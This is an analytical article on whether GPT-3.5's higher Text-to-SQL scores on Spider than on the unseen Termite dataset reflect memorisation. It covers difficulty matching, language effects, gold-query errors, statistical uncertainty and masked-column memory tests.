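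Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing benchmarks in a form that models can answer but can't learn from. Their method relies on how a Transformer, the design behind most language models, processes a prompt. At each layer, the model computes two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every *token* (a word or part of a word). It stores them in a *KV cache* so that it doesn't have to reprocess the prompt for each new token of its answer.

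The model can begin its answer without the text of the prompt if it has this cache and the last token's internal state just before the final layer. The proposal is to publish these numbers in place of the question, alongside the expected answer in plain text. Standard training teaches a model to predict each token of a text from the ones before it, so a developer who scraped the file would have no question text to train on.

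The published form must make it impractical to recover the question, let the model answer about as well as it would from the text, and let evaluators convert it for use in other models, because one model can't directly use another's cache. Al-Lawati and colleagues suggest computing the cache with a widely used "anchor" model and deriving a conversion from the two models' weights. They cite encouraging results from related kinds of conversion, but theirs is a position paper and leaves testing on benchmarks to later work.

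Storing the cache looks manageable. With Llama 2 7B, the cache for 100,000 tokens takes about 50 GB, which compression could reduce to an estimated 350 MB. If a Termite prompt averaged 1,500 tokens, the 202 prompts would take about 150 GB uncompressed or 1 GB compressed.

Security is less certain, because attackers have recovered prompts from KV caches, most easily in models with standard multi-head attention. The attacks are much less effective against many newer models, which share keys and values between attention heads. Llama 2 7B, the basis of the storage estimates, uses standard multi-head attention.

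The claim that nobody can train on such a file also seems too strong. Without the text of the question, a developer could still load the cache, calculate how likely the model is to produce the published answer, and adjust the weights to make that answer more likely. The format would stop accidental training, as Termite's encryption does, but probably not deliberate training.

It also fits Text-to-SQL badly. The expected answer is the gold query, which reveals table names, column names and much of the question if published in plain text. Anyone who reads `SELECT name FROM kiln WHERE kiln_id NOT IN (SELECT kiln_id FROM firing)` can work out the question. The evaluator could publish only the query's result, but scoring the model's own query would still require the database. Commercial services also don't let customers load a cache, so outsiders couldn't have used this method on GPT-3.5. The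 method's main advantage over encryption is that ordinary users would never hold the questions in plain text, so they couldn't leak them by accident.

### How long Termite stays valid

A matched dataset is safe for a model if all its training, including any later fine-tuning, used data from before the first plain-text leak. Nobody can observe that date directly, but Termite's publication dates set some limits on it. Ranaldi and colleagues posted their paper in February 2024, before the dataset link was available. The paper was formally published in August, and the Italian paper linked to a repository in December.

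| Model's training cutoff | What the training data could include | Use of Termite |
|---|---|---|
| Before February 2024 | The students' original databases, if any were online | Safe, apart from that small risk |
| February to November 2024 | The password and possibly the encrypted file | Probably safe |
| December 2024 to November 2025 | Printed fragments and any decrypted copies | Only after checking for a leak |
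| December 2025 or later | Also any model outputs that Nissim and colleagues released | Only after checking for a leak |

GPT-3.5 (cutoff September 2021) and Llama 3.1 (cutoff December 2023) belong in the first row. Models with cutoffs in 2025 or 2026 belong in the last two rows.

How long a dataset stays private depends heavily on how many people use it. Suppose ten research groups hold decrypted copies, and each has a 5% chance per year of putting one online. The chance of at least one public copy is then 40% after one year and 79% after three. With only three groups, it is 37% after three years. These rates are invented, but they illustrate a real conflict. A matched dataset becomes more useful as more groups report scores on it, but each new group also makes a leak more likely.

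Some results remain useful after a leak of Termite, because the leak should only shrink the accuracy gap between Spider and Termite. If a 2026 model still did much worse on Termite, the leak would not explain the difference. Equal scores would be ambiguous, since the model might have memorised both datasets or neither.

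## Checking that the two datasets are equally hard

Ranaldi and colleagues also gave people samples from Termite and Spider, because questions with similar structure can still differ in difficulty.

### Ten annotators and forty questions

The group recruited ten people who know SQL. Six were master's students in computer science, four had graduated, and five of the ten used SQL every day at work. Each person answered 20 randomly chosen questions from Spider and 20 from Termite, in two sittings to reduce errors from tiredness. For each question, they saw a diagram of the database's tables and the links between them, and had to choose the correct query from three options.

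Ranaldi and colleagues made one wrong option by altering the gold query, for example by removing an operation or substituting the wrong column. The other was a real gold query from the same dataset, the one whose words overlapped most with the right answer regardless of their order. For "Show the stadium names without any concert", the options could look like this:

```
A. SELECT name FROM stadium
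   WHERE stadium_id NOT IN (SELECT stadium_id FROM concert)

B. SELECT name FROM stadium
   WHERE stadium_id IN (SELECT stadium_id FROM concert)

C. SELECT name FROM stadium
   EXCEPT
   [names of the stadiums that had a concert in 2014]
```

Option A is the gold query. Option B is the same query without the word NOT, so it lists the stadiums that have hosted a concert. Option C, with its second half in words here to save space, answers a different Spider question, about stadiums with no concert in 2014.

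| Result | Spider sample | Termite sample |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy per annotator | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Accuracy of the majority's choice | 0.975 | 1.0 |
| Fleiss's kappa | 0.79 | 0.85 |

With 20 questions, the majority's accuracy should be a multiple of 0.05. The figure of 0.975 probably means that the annotators split five to five on one question and the tie counted as half right.

*Fleiss's kappa* measures how much a group of people agree beyond what chance would produce:

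```
kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)
```

Observed agreement is the share of pairs of annotators who chose the same option, averaged over the questions. If nine of ten annotators choose A and one chooses B, 36 of the 45 pairs agree, which is 80%. If three options are equally popular, chance agreement is about one third. On that assumption, a kappa of 0.79 means about 86% of pairs agreed, and 0.85 means about 90%.

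Kappa adds little here, because annotators who nearly always choose the right answer also nearly always agree. Ten annotators who were each right 91% of the time and made their mistakes at random would already have a kappa of about 0.75. Kappa also doesn't measure difficulty, since annotators agree perfectly on a question when they all give the same wrong answer.

Ranaldi and colleagues concluded that people find neither dataset harder and that the two are equivalent. Their results make a very large difference in difficulty less likely but are weak evidence against a moderate one.

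### Choosing a query and writing one

The main problem is that the annotators chose from queries they were given, while GPT-3.5 had to write its own. An annotator can reject option C above by noticing that the question never mentions 2014, then choose between A and B by looking for a NOT, without working out how to write an exclusion in SQL.

A multiple-choice test can hide a large difference in difficulty between two datasets. Suppose people can write the right query for 80% of the questions in one dataset and 60% in the other. If they always pick the right option when they can write the query, and pick it 85% of the time when they can't, they would score 97% and 94% on the multiple-choice test, a difference of three points instead of 20.

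The wrong options may also have been easier to reject for Termite. Spider has more than twice as many questions per database, so a search for the most similar query will tend to find a closer one there. That alone could give the annotators a slightly higher score on Termite, even if its questions were as hard as Spider's or harder.

The samples are also small. If all ten annotators misread one question, a dataset's mean accuracy falls by five points, more than the three-point difference in the results. The mix of hardness levels differs between the two full datasets, and Ranaldi and colleagues don't report it for the random samples.

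The annotators and the model also had different information. GPT-3.5 received a database dump, while the annotators received a diagram, which usually makes the links between tables easy to see. Any undeclared links in Termite would therefore handicap the model more than the annotators.

Even a perfect test on people would only measure difficulty for people. *Prompting LLMs in Italian language for Text-to-SQL translation* (2023), an earlier paper from the same university, gives an idea of how much difficulty depends on who is answering. Ranaldi, Ruzzetti and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and Claude Instant, a small model from Anthropic, questions about three databases that had never been on the web. They then removed the vowels from all table and column names, so that "capacity" would become "cpcty", and asked again. There were 12 questions at each of three levels.

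| Model | Names | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Intact | 12 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-3.5 | Without vowels | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| Claude Instant | Intact | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| Claude Instant | Without vowels | 9 | 6 | 7 |

On the hard questions, the two models did about equally well with intact names. When the vowels were removed from the names, GPT-3.5 fell from seven correct answers to none, while Claude Instant got only one fewer right. The samples are small, but GPT-3.5's drop is unlikely to be chance. A change in naming that barely affects one solver can therefore make another fail, and a panel of people may not react as GPT-3.5 does.

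### The language of Termite

Termite's columns and questions are probably in Italian, like most of its database names. The contamination study and the later Italian paper give matching scores and statistics. The matching share of compound column names is especially strong evidence, because translation would have changed it. For example, the compound name "data_nascita" becomes the single word "birthdate" in English.

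Spider and Termite then differ in both content and language. A model that has memorised nothing may still do worse in Italian because it has seen much less Italian than English text, especially alongside SQL.

The best available estimates of this effect come from MultiSpider, which translates Spider's questions and schemas into other languages. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Text-to-SQL*, ran seven Text-to-SQL methods on it, all using GPT-4o. On average, execution accuracy was lower than in English by about half a point in German, French and Spanish, five points in Chinese, six in Vietnamese and seven in Japanese. Their own multi-agent system, using OpenAI's o1 model, lost about three points in each of the three European languages.

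Italian is close to French and Spanish, so these results point to a small effect. However, GPT-3.5 is older and weaker than GPT-4o, and older systems had larger losses. *MultiSpider* (2022), which introduced the translations, reports an average loss of 6.1 points outside English for the parsers of its time. One reason was that English Spider questions often repeat the words in the column names, and translation breaks some of these matches. Questions written in Italian for an Italian schema need not have that problem. The newer figures may also understate GPT-4o's losses, because the translations have been public since 2022 and may have been in its training data.

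The vowel experiment also used Italian questions, and its results are some evidence that GPT-3.5 could handle them. With intact names, the model answered all 12 easy questions correctly, on databases with 16 to 20 tables. But a model with a true accuracy of 78% would get all 12 right about one time in 20, so Italian could still have lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by several points.

Language could plausibly account for anywhere from almost none to about six points of the gap between Spider and Termite. It may also have distorted the human test in the opposite direction. If the ten annotators were mostly Italian, as seems likely for a study run in Rome, they read Termite in their first language and Spider in their second, which would make Termite look easier for people while it was harder for GPT-3.5.

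Translating Termite into English would remove the language effect from the gap between GPT-3.5's scores on Spider and Termite, while keeping the content new to the model. The difference between the model's scores on the two versions of Termite would measure the language effect directly.

### A trap in matching by human scores

To match difficulty, a builder might test many candidate questions on people and keep a selection on which they score as well as on the benchmark. This can itself create a gap between the two datasets, even though it sounds safer than matching by structure alone. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) reports this problem in a replica of ImageNet, a benchmark in which a model must name the object in a photograph.

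Another group had built the replica, ImageNet-v2, to find out whether years of tuning models against the same test images had inflated their scores. Models scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new images. The group had tried to make the two datasets equally hard by matching their images' *selection frequency*, the share of paid annotators who agree that an image shows the object in its label. They collected candidate images from Flickr, had about ten annotators judge each one, and chose images so that the distribution of selection frequencies matched ImageNet's.

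Ten judgements give only a rough estimate of an image's true selection frequency. The Flickr pool contained many poor images, and some of these got high scores by luck. Fewer of ImageNet's high scores were due to luck, because its creators had already removed most of the poor images. Matching the measured scores therefore left the new images worse than the old ones.

The same thing could happen in Text-to-SQL. Suppose a benchmark has 80 plain questions, which everyone answers correctly, and 20 tricky ones, which people answer correctly half the time. Someone building the unseen dataset writes a large pool of candidate questions, half plain and half tricky, and gives every question in the benchmark and the pool to two testers.

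In the benchmark, both testers are right on all 80 plain questions and, by luck, on five of the tricky ones. The builder therefore needs 85 new questions that both testers got right. In every 100 candidates, both testers are right on 50 plain questions and, on average, 12.5 tricky ones, so only 80% of the new questions, or 68 of the 85, are plain.

| Testers who were right | Benchmark questions | Plain questions among them | New questions | Plain questions among them |
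|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 85 | 80 | 85 | 68 |
| One | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Neither | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The testers average 90% on both datasets, but the new one has 32 tricky questions out of 100 and the benchmark has 20. A model that has memorised nothing and gets 90% of plain questions and 40% of tricky ones right would score 80% on the benchmark and 74% on the new dataset, a six-point gap that comes entirely from how the questions were selected.

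Reusing the original testers' answers can't reveal the problem, because the builder chose the questions to make those answers match. New testers would reveal it by averaging 90% on the benchmark and 84% on the new dataset. Starting with four testers per question instead of two reduces the false gap to less than two points. If the pool had the same mix of plain and tricky questions as the benchmark, there would be no false gap.

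Engstrom and colleagues collected 40 fresh judgements per image. The replica's average selection frequency had been slightly higher than ImageNet's in the original measurements (73% against 71%), but it was clearly lower in the new ones (80.7% against 85.2%). They also repeated the matching with five of the original annotators per image instead of ten. The accuracy drop grew from 12 to 14 points, as one would expect if noise in the scores was causing part of it.

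They then estimated how models would have done on replica images with the same true selection frequencies as ImageNet's. Reweighting the images by the 40 new judgements cut the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Because 40 judgements still give a noisy estimate, they fitted a statistical model of the true frequencies, which reduced the drop to 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5. More than two thirds of the apparent loss was due to the matching. The remaining drop could come from tuning to the old test images or other differences between the two sets.

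Termite doesn't have this problem, because Ranaldi and colleagues tested people on samples from the finished dataset and did not use the answers to select questions. They matched the datasets on hardness level, which is determined from the gold query by a fixed rule and so isn't affected by chance.

But hardness levels are only a rough guide to difficulty, so matching on them can also leave two datasets unequally hard. Questions vary within a level, particularly the extra-hard one. If Termite's writers tended to write more demanding questions than Spider's students did, Termite would be harder at every level even though its grades matched Spider's. Adding testers would not fix this, because the grades contain no random noise to average out. Termite could equally be easier than Spider, which would hide some memorisation.

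### Wrong gold queries

A model can also lose points because the reference answer (the gold query) is wrong. If a fraction *e* of a dataset's gold queries are wrong and correct queries are marked wrong on all of those questions, a model that gets a fraction *a* of the other questions right will score *a*(1 − *e*). If *a* is 80%, the model will score 76% on a benchmark with 5% wrong gold queries and 68% on a new dataset with 15%. This eight-point gap arises without any memorisation or difference in question difficulty.

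Errors at this rate are possible. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) audited 498 questions from BIRD and the 121 questions in Spider 2.0-Snow that have public gold queries. Spider 2.0-Snow is a successor to Spider with far larger schemas and longer queries. An AI agent examined each question by running test queries on the database and reported any faults it found. Two people independently checked every reported fault, and a group of four settled disagreements. The team then looked for the same kinds of mistake in other questions on the same databases. For BIRD, it also included 161 faulty questions that an earlier audit had found.

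| Kind of error | BIRD | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|
| The query does not do what the question asks | 77 | 37 |
| The query misuses the data or schema | 152 | 44 |
| The annotator's background knowledge is wrong | 28 | 9 |
| The question is ambiguous | 78 | 18 |
| **Questions with at least one error** | **263 (52.8%)** | **76 (62.8%)** |

One BIRD question asks for the school with the most pupils in grades 1 to 12, but its gold query uses a column that also counts kindergarten pupils. In another BIRD database, an event can have several budget rows, and some gold queries use single rows where they should add them up.

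Careful procedures had not prevented these errors. BIRD's creators had two people annotate each question separately and an expert review the result. The Spider 2.0 team had corrected 45% of its examples in a first round of checks and 5% in a second. (The audit used the gold queries as they stood in August 2025, and the team updated them that October.)

The totals include ambiguous questions, so they overstate how often the gold query is wrong. A better guide is a random sample of 100 BIRD questions that Jin and Zhu corrected by hand. They changed 48 of them, including 41 gold queries. In six cases they also added rows to the database, because wrong queries would otherwise have returned the right result.

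They then tested 16 Text-to-SQL systems on both versions of the sample. On average, a system gained 16.4 correct answers and lost 8.0, a net rise of about eight points. The effect varied greatly between systems. CHESS rose from 62% to 81%, while SFT CodeS-15B fell from 56% to 52%. A dataset builder therefore can't correct for errors by subtracting the same amount from every model's gap.

Part of CHESS's rise came from gold queries that counted repeated values when they should have counted each value once. CHESS had answered these questions correctly and lost points for it. On two of them, SFT CodeS-15B had made the same mistake as the annotators and gained points. Systems that have learned an annotation team's habits can gain points from its errors, and a model that has memorised a benchmark's gold queries can gain even more. Errors in the original benchmark can therefore widen a gap that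 really is due to memory, whereas errors in the new dataset produce a false gap.

These error rates may not apply to Spider or Termite, whose schemas are much smaller and queries shorter. The annotator test gives a little direct evidence about Termite, since the majority chose the gold query on all 20 sampled questions. If 14% of Termite's gold queries were plainly wrong, a random sample of 20 would include none of them only about 5% of the time. But the annotators could only choose the best of three options, so they could easily have chosen a gold query with a subtle fault, such as counting repeated values.

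### Checks for a builder

Some of these problems are cheap to avoid, and a builder can measure most of the rest before testing any model for memorisation.

- Keep the language, the style of the questions and the form of the prompt the same for both datasets. If the languages have to differ, test a translation of the new dataset as well.
- Have people write queries for a sample from each dataset, working from the same database dump that the model receives, and score their queries as one would score a model's. The sample should contain equal numbers of questions from each hardness level, with the two datasets mixed together.
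- Make the sample large. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between 70% and 60% accuracy requires about 350 independent answers per dataset. The ten annotators gave 200 per dataset, and these were not independent, because all ten answered the same 20 questions. Adding questions helps more than adding people.
- If the results lead to any rewriting or replacement of questions, repeat the comparison with people who have not seen either sample.
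- Have the same reviewers audit the gold queries of both datasets by the same procedure, publish both error rates, and calculate the accuracy gap with and without the faulty questions.
- Run both datasets on models that cannot have memorised either one, since any gap in their scores has to come from something other than memory.

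## The drop in accuracy from Spider to Termite

Ranaldi and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the questions from both datasets, using the same prompts and scoring. Newer models have since replaced GPT-3.5, so the scores are mainly useful as an example of the method.

### Prompting and scoring

Ranaldi and colleagues held a separate conversation with GPT-3.5 for each question. They first sent the database dump, and the model replied with a summary. For car_1, a Spider database about cars, the summary began by listing the six tables that the dump creates. The researchers then sent the question with the instruction "Translate in SQL the following query. Answer using only SQL." They included no worked examples, because examples can change a model's accuracy for reasons unrelated to contamination.

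GPT-3.5 wrote one summary per database, and the researchers reused it for every question about that database. This gave the questions the same starting point, but one mistake in a summary could make many answers wrong.

The prompt had a good chance of helping GPT-3.5 recall any Spider data it had memorised. Spider stores its databases as dumps, and each Spider conversation opened with text from one. If Spider's files were in GPT-3.5's training data, the model had already seen that text.

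The group scored answers by test suite accuracy, which prevents sparser tables in one dataset from creating a false gap. Automatic scoring covered 97% of the queries. Three people who know SQL judged the rest, which used functions that the database software lacked.

If that 3% refers to both datasets together, it comes to about 37 queries. Ranaldi and colleagues don't report how many were from Termite. If the queries made up 3% of each dataset, they could change either score by at most three points, but if all 37 were from Termite, they would make up 18% of it.

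### Accuracy by hardness level

| Hardness level | Spider | Termite | Accuracy gap | Standard error | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90.11% | 74.00% | 16.1 | 7.2 | 0.4 to 31.8 |
| Medium | 77.21% | 67.06% | 10.2 | 8.7 | −8.6 to 28.9 |
| Hard | 48.83% | 28.33% | 20.5 | 9.2 | 1.2 to 39.8 |
| Extra-hard | 30.94% | 31.14% | −0.2 | 9.8 | −20.7 to 20.3 |

GPT-3.5 got about 10% of easy questions wrong on Spider and 26% on Termite. The gap was largest on hard questions and absent on extra-hard ones.

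These accuracies come from the February 2024 preprint. Ranaldi and colleagues published the conference version that August with the same abstract, and the Termite scores in their Italian paper from December match the preprint's.

The last two columns of the table are not in the study, which calls GPT-3.5 "significantly better" on Spider without reporting a significance test. It does print a spread next to each average. Recalculating these spreads from the scores for individual databases shows that they are standard deviations across databases. That is enough to work out a standard error for each gap. For easy questions, the standard deviation is 11.65 points over Spider's 20 databases and 21.19 points over Termite's ten:

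```
standard error = sqrt(11.65^2 / 20 + 21.19^2 / 10)
               = sqrt(6.8 + 44.9)
               = 7.2 points
```

Termite contributes 44.9 of the 51.7 under the square root. It has half as many databases as Spider and only about five easy questions in each, so one answer changes a database's score by about 20 points. The calculation uses fewer Spider databases for the hard level (19) and the extra-hard level (16), because some have no questions at those levels. With so few databases, the 95% margin is a little over two standard errors.

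The calculation treats each database as one observation because the questions in a database share a schema, a dump and, in this experiment, a summary. If Termite's 202 questions were independent, the standard error of its average over the four levels would be about 3.2 points. Based on the spread between databases, the standard error is 4.2 points, so the 202 questions provide about as much information as 120 independent ones.

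The claim is that GPT-3.5 does worse on databases it has not seen. A thousand more questions about the same ten schemas would provide little evidence of whether this holds for other unseen databases.

Tested individually, the gaps on easy and hard questions are barely statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and the medium gap is not significant. Testing four levels makes it more likely that at least one gap will appear significant by chance, and neither the easy nor the hard gap passes the stricter 1.25% threshold that corrects for this.

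Averaging accuracy across the levels within each database allows a single test instead of several. Fifteen Spider databases have questions at all four levels, and GPT-3.5 averaged 61.5% on them, compared with 50.1% on Termite's ten. The gap is 11.4 points, with a standard error of 5.1 and a 95% interval from 0.6 to 22.2. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 25.

GPT-3.5 therefore probably did worse on Termite, but the size of the drop is very uncertain. Later papers tend to cite the result without mentioning this uncertainty. *SPENCE* (2026), which looks for contamination by rewording benchmark questions, describes "large performance drops" on Termite and takes them as a sign that high Spider scores may partly reflect contamination. The drops are large on average, but the data are compatible with a drop of only one point.

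Even a real drop might not come from memorisation. If Termite's questions were in Italian, language alone could account for up to about six of the 11 points, and the remaining five would be well within the margin of error. Ranaldi and colleagues accept that a gap is not sufficient evidence of contamination, so they ran a further test with the foreign keys removed.

### Results for individual databases

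GPT-3.5's Termite scores, rounded to whole percentages, were:

| Termite database | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extra-hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| galleria | 80 | 100 | 67 | 30 | 69 |
| farma | 100 | 75 | 0 | 75 | 63 |
| centri | 100 | 100 | 0 | 25 | 56 |
| voli | 80 | 100 | 25 | 20 | 56 |
| bowling | 100 | 56 | 33 | 14 | 51 |
| pratica | 60 | 50 | 33 | 57 | 50 |
| farmacia | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 | 50 |
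| hackathon | 60 | 50 | 25 | 50 | 46 |
| coronavirus | 60 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| recensioni | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Scores on the 15 Spider databases with questions at all four difficulty levels range from 42% (car_1) to 79% (network_1), overlapping heavily with Termite's. Only two Termite databases, coronavirus and recensioni, score below Spider's lowest, and four Spider databases score above Termite's highest. On concert_singer, GPT-3.5 answered all four easy questions correctly, 15 of the 24 medium ones, eight of the 13 hard ones and two of the four extra-hard ones. It did about equally well on the two flight databases, averaging 59% on Spider's flight_2 and 56% on Termite's voli, though voli has only 17 questions.

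The overall result is fragile: removing one of the ten databases, recensioni, shrinks the gap from 11.4 to 8.0 points, with a 95% interval (−0.5 to 16.5) that includes zero. This does not justify excluding recensioni, since any collection of unseen databases will contain some difficult ones.

Memorisation can't explain why GPT-3.5 scored so much lower on recensioni than on galleria, because it had presumably seen neither. The cause must be difficulty, chance or a poor summary. Some later results suggest difficulty. Nissim and colleagues found that two smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and ANITA 8B, also did badly on recensioni, scoring 22% and 11%, well below their averages across Termite. Llama 3.1 70B did not do badly on it.

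For the other databases, GPT-3.5's scores do not reliably predict how other models do. Llama 3.1 70B got 73% on pratica and 25% on bowling, while GPT-3.5 averaged 50% and 51%. Across all ten databases, the correlation between the two models' scores is about −0.4, which is compatible with no relationship in a sample this small. The two studies used different prompts and averaged their scores differently, which may have weakened any real relationship.

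Averaging by database also affects the Spider figures. Spider's validation split has 120 questions about world_1 and only four about real_estate_properties, yet each database counts equally at every difficulty level where it has questions. GPT-3.5's score of 0% on hard questions about real_estate_properties lowers Spider's hard average by almost three points. These averages are therefore not directly comparable with leaderboard scores, which give every question the same weight.

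### The missing gap on extra-hard questions

If memory of Spider helped GPT-3.5 on hard questions, we would expect it to help somewhat on extra-hard ones too. The lack of a gap on extra-hard questions may be due to chance. The gap on hard questions is about 21 points larger, but the standard error of that difference is about 13 points. A true gap of 10 or even 20 points on extra-hard questions would also fit the data.

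If the gap really is absent on extra-hard questions, one possible explanation is that models fail to recall long queries. The extra-hard concert_singer query about the stadium with the most concerts needs a join, a date filter, grouping, sorting and a limit. A model that recalls each part correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, would recall the whole query only 59% of the time. This explains the absence only if the benefit on other questions came from recalling whole queries, because a model that remembers Spider's schemas should still have an advantage on extra-hard questions, which often require several tables.

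A related possibility is that these questions are too difficult for memory to make much difference. Suppose a correct answer requires choosing the right tables and columns and also getting the SQL logic right. Memory of the schema raises the first chance from 80% to 95% and leaves the second unchanged:

| Chance of getting the logic right | Score without memory | Score with memory | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
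| 95% | 76% | 90% | 14 points |
| 50% | 40% | 48% | 8 points |
| 33% | 26% | 31% | 5 points |

The first row resembles GPT-3.5's results on easy questions, and the gap in the last row is too small to distinguish reliably from zero with ten Termite databases. But if this account is right, the gap should shrink steadily as questions get harder, and the measured gap was largest on hard questions. The margins of error are wide enough to allow for this discrepancy.

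Termite's extra-hard questions may also be easier than Spider's, despite having the same difficulty grade. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by 18 points from hard to extra-hard questions on Spider, but rose by three points on Termite. If the model had no memory of Termite, the rise comes from the questions themselves, and easier questions on Termite could hide an advantage that memory gave the model on Spider.

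The rise is mostly due to two databases, farma and pratica, where GPT-3.5 got 75% and 57% of the extra-hard questions right, compared with an average of 22% on the other eight. Nissim and colleagues also found that the two Llama models and ANITA generally had higher error rates on Termite at higher hardness levels, which is some evidence that the extra-hard questions are not easy.

The three explanations are compatible with each other, and the scores are too noisy to separate them.

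### Evidence from other models

Ranaldi and colleagues ran the full comparison only on GPT-3.5. They mention small pilot experiments that suggested contamination also affects GPT-4, but they give no scores, so readers cannot judge the size of the effect or whether it exceeded chance.

The four open-weight models that Nissim and colleagues tested have no matching Spider scores. Scores from other papers can't be substituted, because published systems often add worked examples, extra processing steps or several attempts per question, and any of these can change accuracy by more than the gap between Spider and Termite.

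### How many databases would be enough

With 15 Spider databases and ten Termite databases, the comparison has at least an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the true gap is about 14 points or more. A smaller gap could still matter, since five points can easily separate neighbouring systems on a leaderboard.

The number of databases required depends on how much scores vary between them. Averaged over the four hardness levels, the standard deviation is 11.0 points for Spider and 13.4 for Termite. For an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gap at the usual 95% level, the calculation is:

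```
databases in each dataset = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 × (11.0^2 + 13.4^2) / 5^2
                          = about 95
```

At Termite's rate of 20 questions per database, that means about 1,900 new questions. Detecting a five-point gap at a single hardness level would take more databases, from about 180 per dataset for easy questions to about 370 for extra-hard ones.

Detecting a five-point gap would require more Spider databases as well as a larger Termite. The total standard error would have to be 1.8 points or less, but the spread among the 20 databases in Spider's validation split alone contributes about 2.5. Including Spider's other splits would bring its total to 206 databases. Assuming a similar spread, about 70 new databases would then be enough, which is still seven times the size of Termite.

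Writing 20 questions per database at each level, instead of five, would reduce the number of databases required only from 95 to about 70. The extra questions would reduce chance variation in the new dataset's scores, but real differences between databases would remain.

Twin databases, like the pottery workshop modelled on concert_singer, would be more efficient because an unusually difficult schema would affect both sides of the comparison. If scores on twins had a correlation of 0.5, about 48 pairs would be enough to detect a five-point gap. The Spider half already exists, so a builder would have to write only 48 databases and about 960 questions.

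## Masked column names and removed foreign keys as tests of memory

GPT-3.5 probably did worse on Termite than on Spider, but Italian questions, harder schemas or chance could each explain much of the difference. Ranaldi and colleagues therefore added two tests in which memory of Spider should have a more specific effect. In one, they hid some column names in each database dump and asked GPT-3.5 to fill them in. In the other, they deleted the foreign keys and sample rows and repeated the Text-to-SQL test, expecting a model that remembers a schema to manage without them.

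### Filling in hidden column names

Ranaldi and colleagues replaced a quarter of the column names in each table with a placeholder. They also removed the rows, because a row containing "France" would give away a column called Country. In concert_singer, the singer table could then look like this:

```
CREATE TABLE singer (
  Singer_ID int,
  Name text,
  ________ text,
  Song_Name text,
  ________ text,
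  Age int,
  Is_male bool
);
```

The hidden names are Country and Song_release_year. Someone who has never seen Spider could easily guess Country. Song_Year, Release_Date and Genre are all reasonable guesses for the other name, so a model that writes exactly "Song_release_year" is probably recalling it.

The score, which the study calls *DC-accuracy* (DC stands for data contamination), is the share of hidden names that the model restores exactly:

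```
DC-accuracy = hidden names restored exactly / hidden names
```

The study's own formula divides by "# of columns", which must mean the hidden columns, since otherwise no score could exceed 25%.

| | Spider | Termite |
|---|---|---|
| Databases with a reported score | 19 | 10 |
| Mean DC-accuracy | 33.42% | 13.21% |
| Standard deviation across databases | 33.01 | 18.70 |
| Standard error of the mean | 7.6 | 5.9 |
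| Best database | 100% | 44% |
| Databases with a score of zero | 6 | 6 |

The difference between the means is 20.2 points, with a standard error of 9.6 and a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 40. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in 20, so the evidence is about as strong as the evidence for the accuracy gap.

GPT-3.5 restored every masked column name in two Spider databases, network_1 and voter_1, and 78% of those in concert_singer. It restored none in six others, including flight_2 and car_1. Even if Spider's database dumps were in its training data, the model had not memorised all of them word for word.

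The scores for individual databases are also coarse. A quarter of a typical database's 22 columns is five or six names, so each name changes the score by nearly 20 points. The network_1 database has only seven columns in three tables, and its perfect score may be based on as few as three names. Without this database, the difference between Spider and Termite falls to 16.5 points and the 95% interval includes zero.

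### Names that are easy to guess

GPT-3.5 restored 13% of the hidden column names in Termite, which it had presumably never seen, so some correct answers are guesses. Ranaldi and colleagues acknowledge that a model can deduce names from the table's name and its other columns. Comparing the two datasets therefore tests memory only if their column names are equally easy to guess.

A moderate difference in how predictable the column names are would be enough to produce this result. Suppose a model with no memory of either dataset correctly guesses 60% of conventional names, such as Name or Country, and 5% of other names. If half of Spider's hidden names and a fifth of Termite's are conventional, the model will score 32.5% on Spider and 16% on Termite. These proportions are invented, but the resulting scores are close to the real ones.

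Ranaldi and colleagues matched the datasets on compound names and abbreviations, but neither property measures how predictable a name is. In concert_singer's stadium table, Capacity and Average are both single words written in full. Most people would think of a capacity column for a stadium, but few would call a column of attendance figures "Average".

Language probably matters more in this test than in Text-to-SQL, where the model can copy column names from the dump. If Termite's columns are in Italian, GPT-3.5 had to produce the exact Italian names. An Italian designer could call a date of birth "data_nascita", "data_di_nascita" or "nascita", and the test accepts only one.

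Hidden names may also have been visible elsewhere in the dump. If the test hides Stadium_ID in the concert table, the name still appears in the stadium table and may appear twice more in the foreign key declaration. Ranaldi and colleagues don't say whether they hid these copies. Spider has slightly more foreign keys per column than Termite, so its dumps may have contained slightly more names that a model could copy.

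If memory of a schema raised GPT-3.5's Text-to-SQL accuracy, the model should have done better on the Spider databases whose masked column names it restored more accurately, and it did. For the 14 databases that have a DC-accuracy score and questions at all four hardness levels, the correlation between DC-accuracy and average Text-to-SQL accuracy is 0.65. Without network_1, which has the highest value on both measures, it is 0.53.

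Memory could explain this pattern, but so could conventional schemas, because conventional names are easier to guess and easier to match with the words of a question. Termite could in principle separate the two explanations, since memory can't cause such a correlation there. However, six of its ten databases are at zero, which leaves little variation to analyse.

### Knowing the database without knowing the benchmark

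Even a model that does recall a schema may have learned it elsewhere, because many of Spider's databases came from public sources. The network_1 database, one of the two with a perfect score, closely resembles a well-known exercise from Stanford's database course about a social network of high-school students. *DB5 Stanford SQL Course Exercises (Part 2)*, a web page of worked answers, appeared in February 2018, seven months before the Spider paper. *SQL exercises from the Stanford DB course*, another such page, describes the main table, which has the same three columns as Spider's.

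| Table | Columns in the Stanford exercise | Columns in Spider's network_1 |
|---|---|---|
| Highschooler | ID, name, grade | ID, name, grade |
| Friend | ID1, ID2 | student_id, friend_id |
| Likes | ID1, ID2 | student_id, liked_id |

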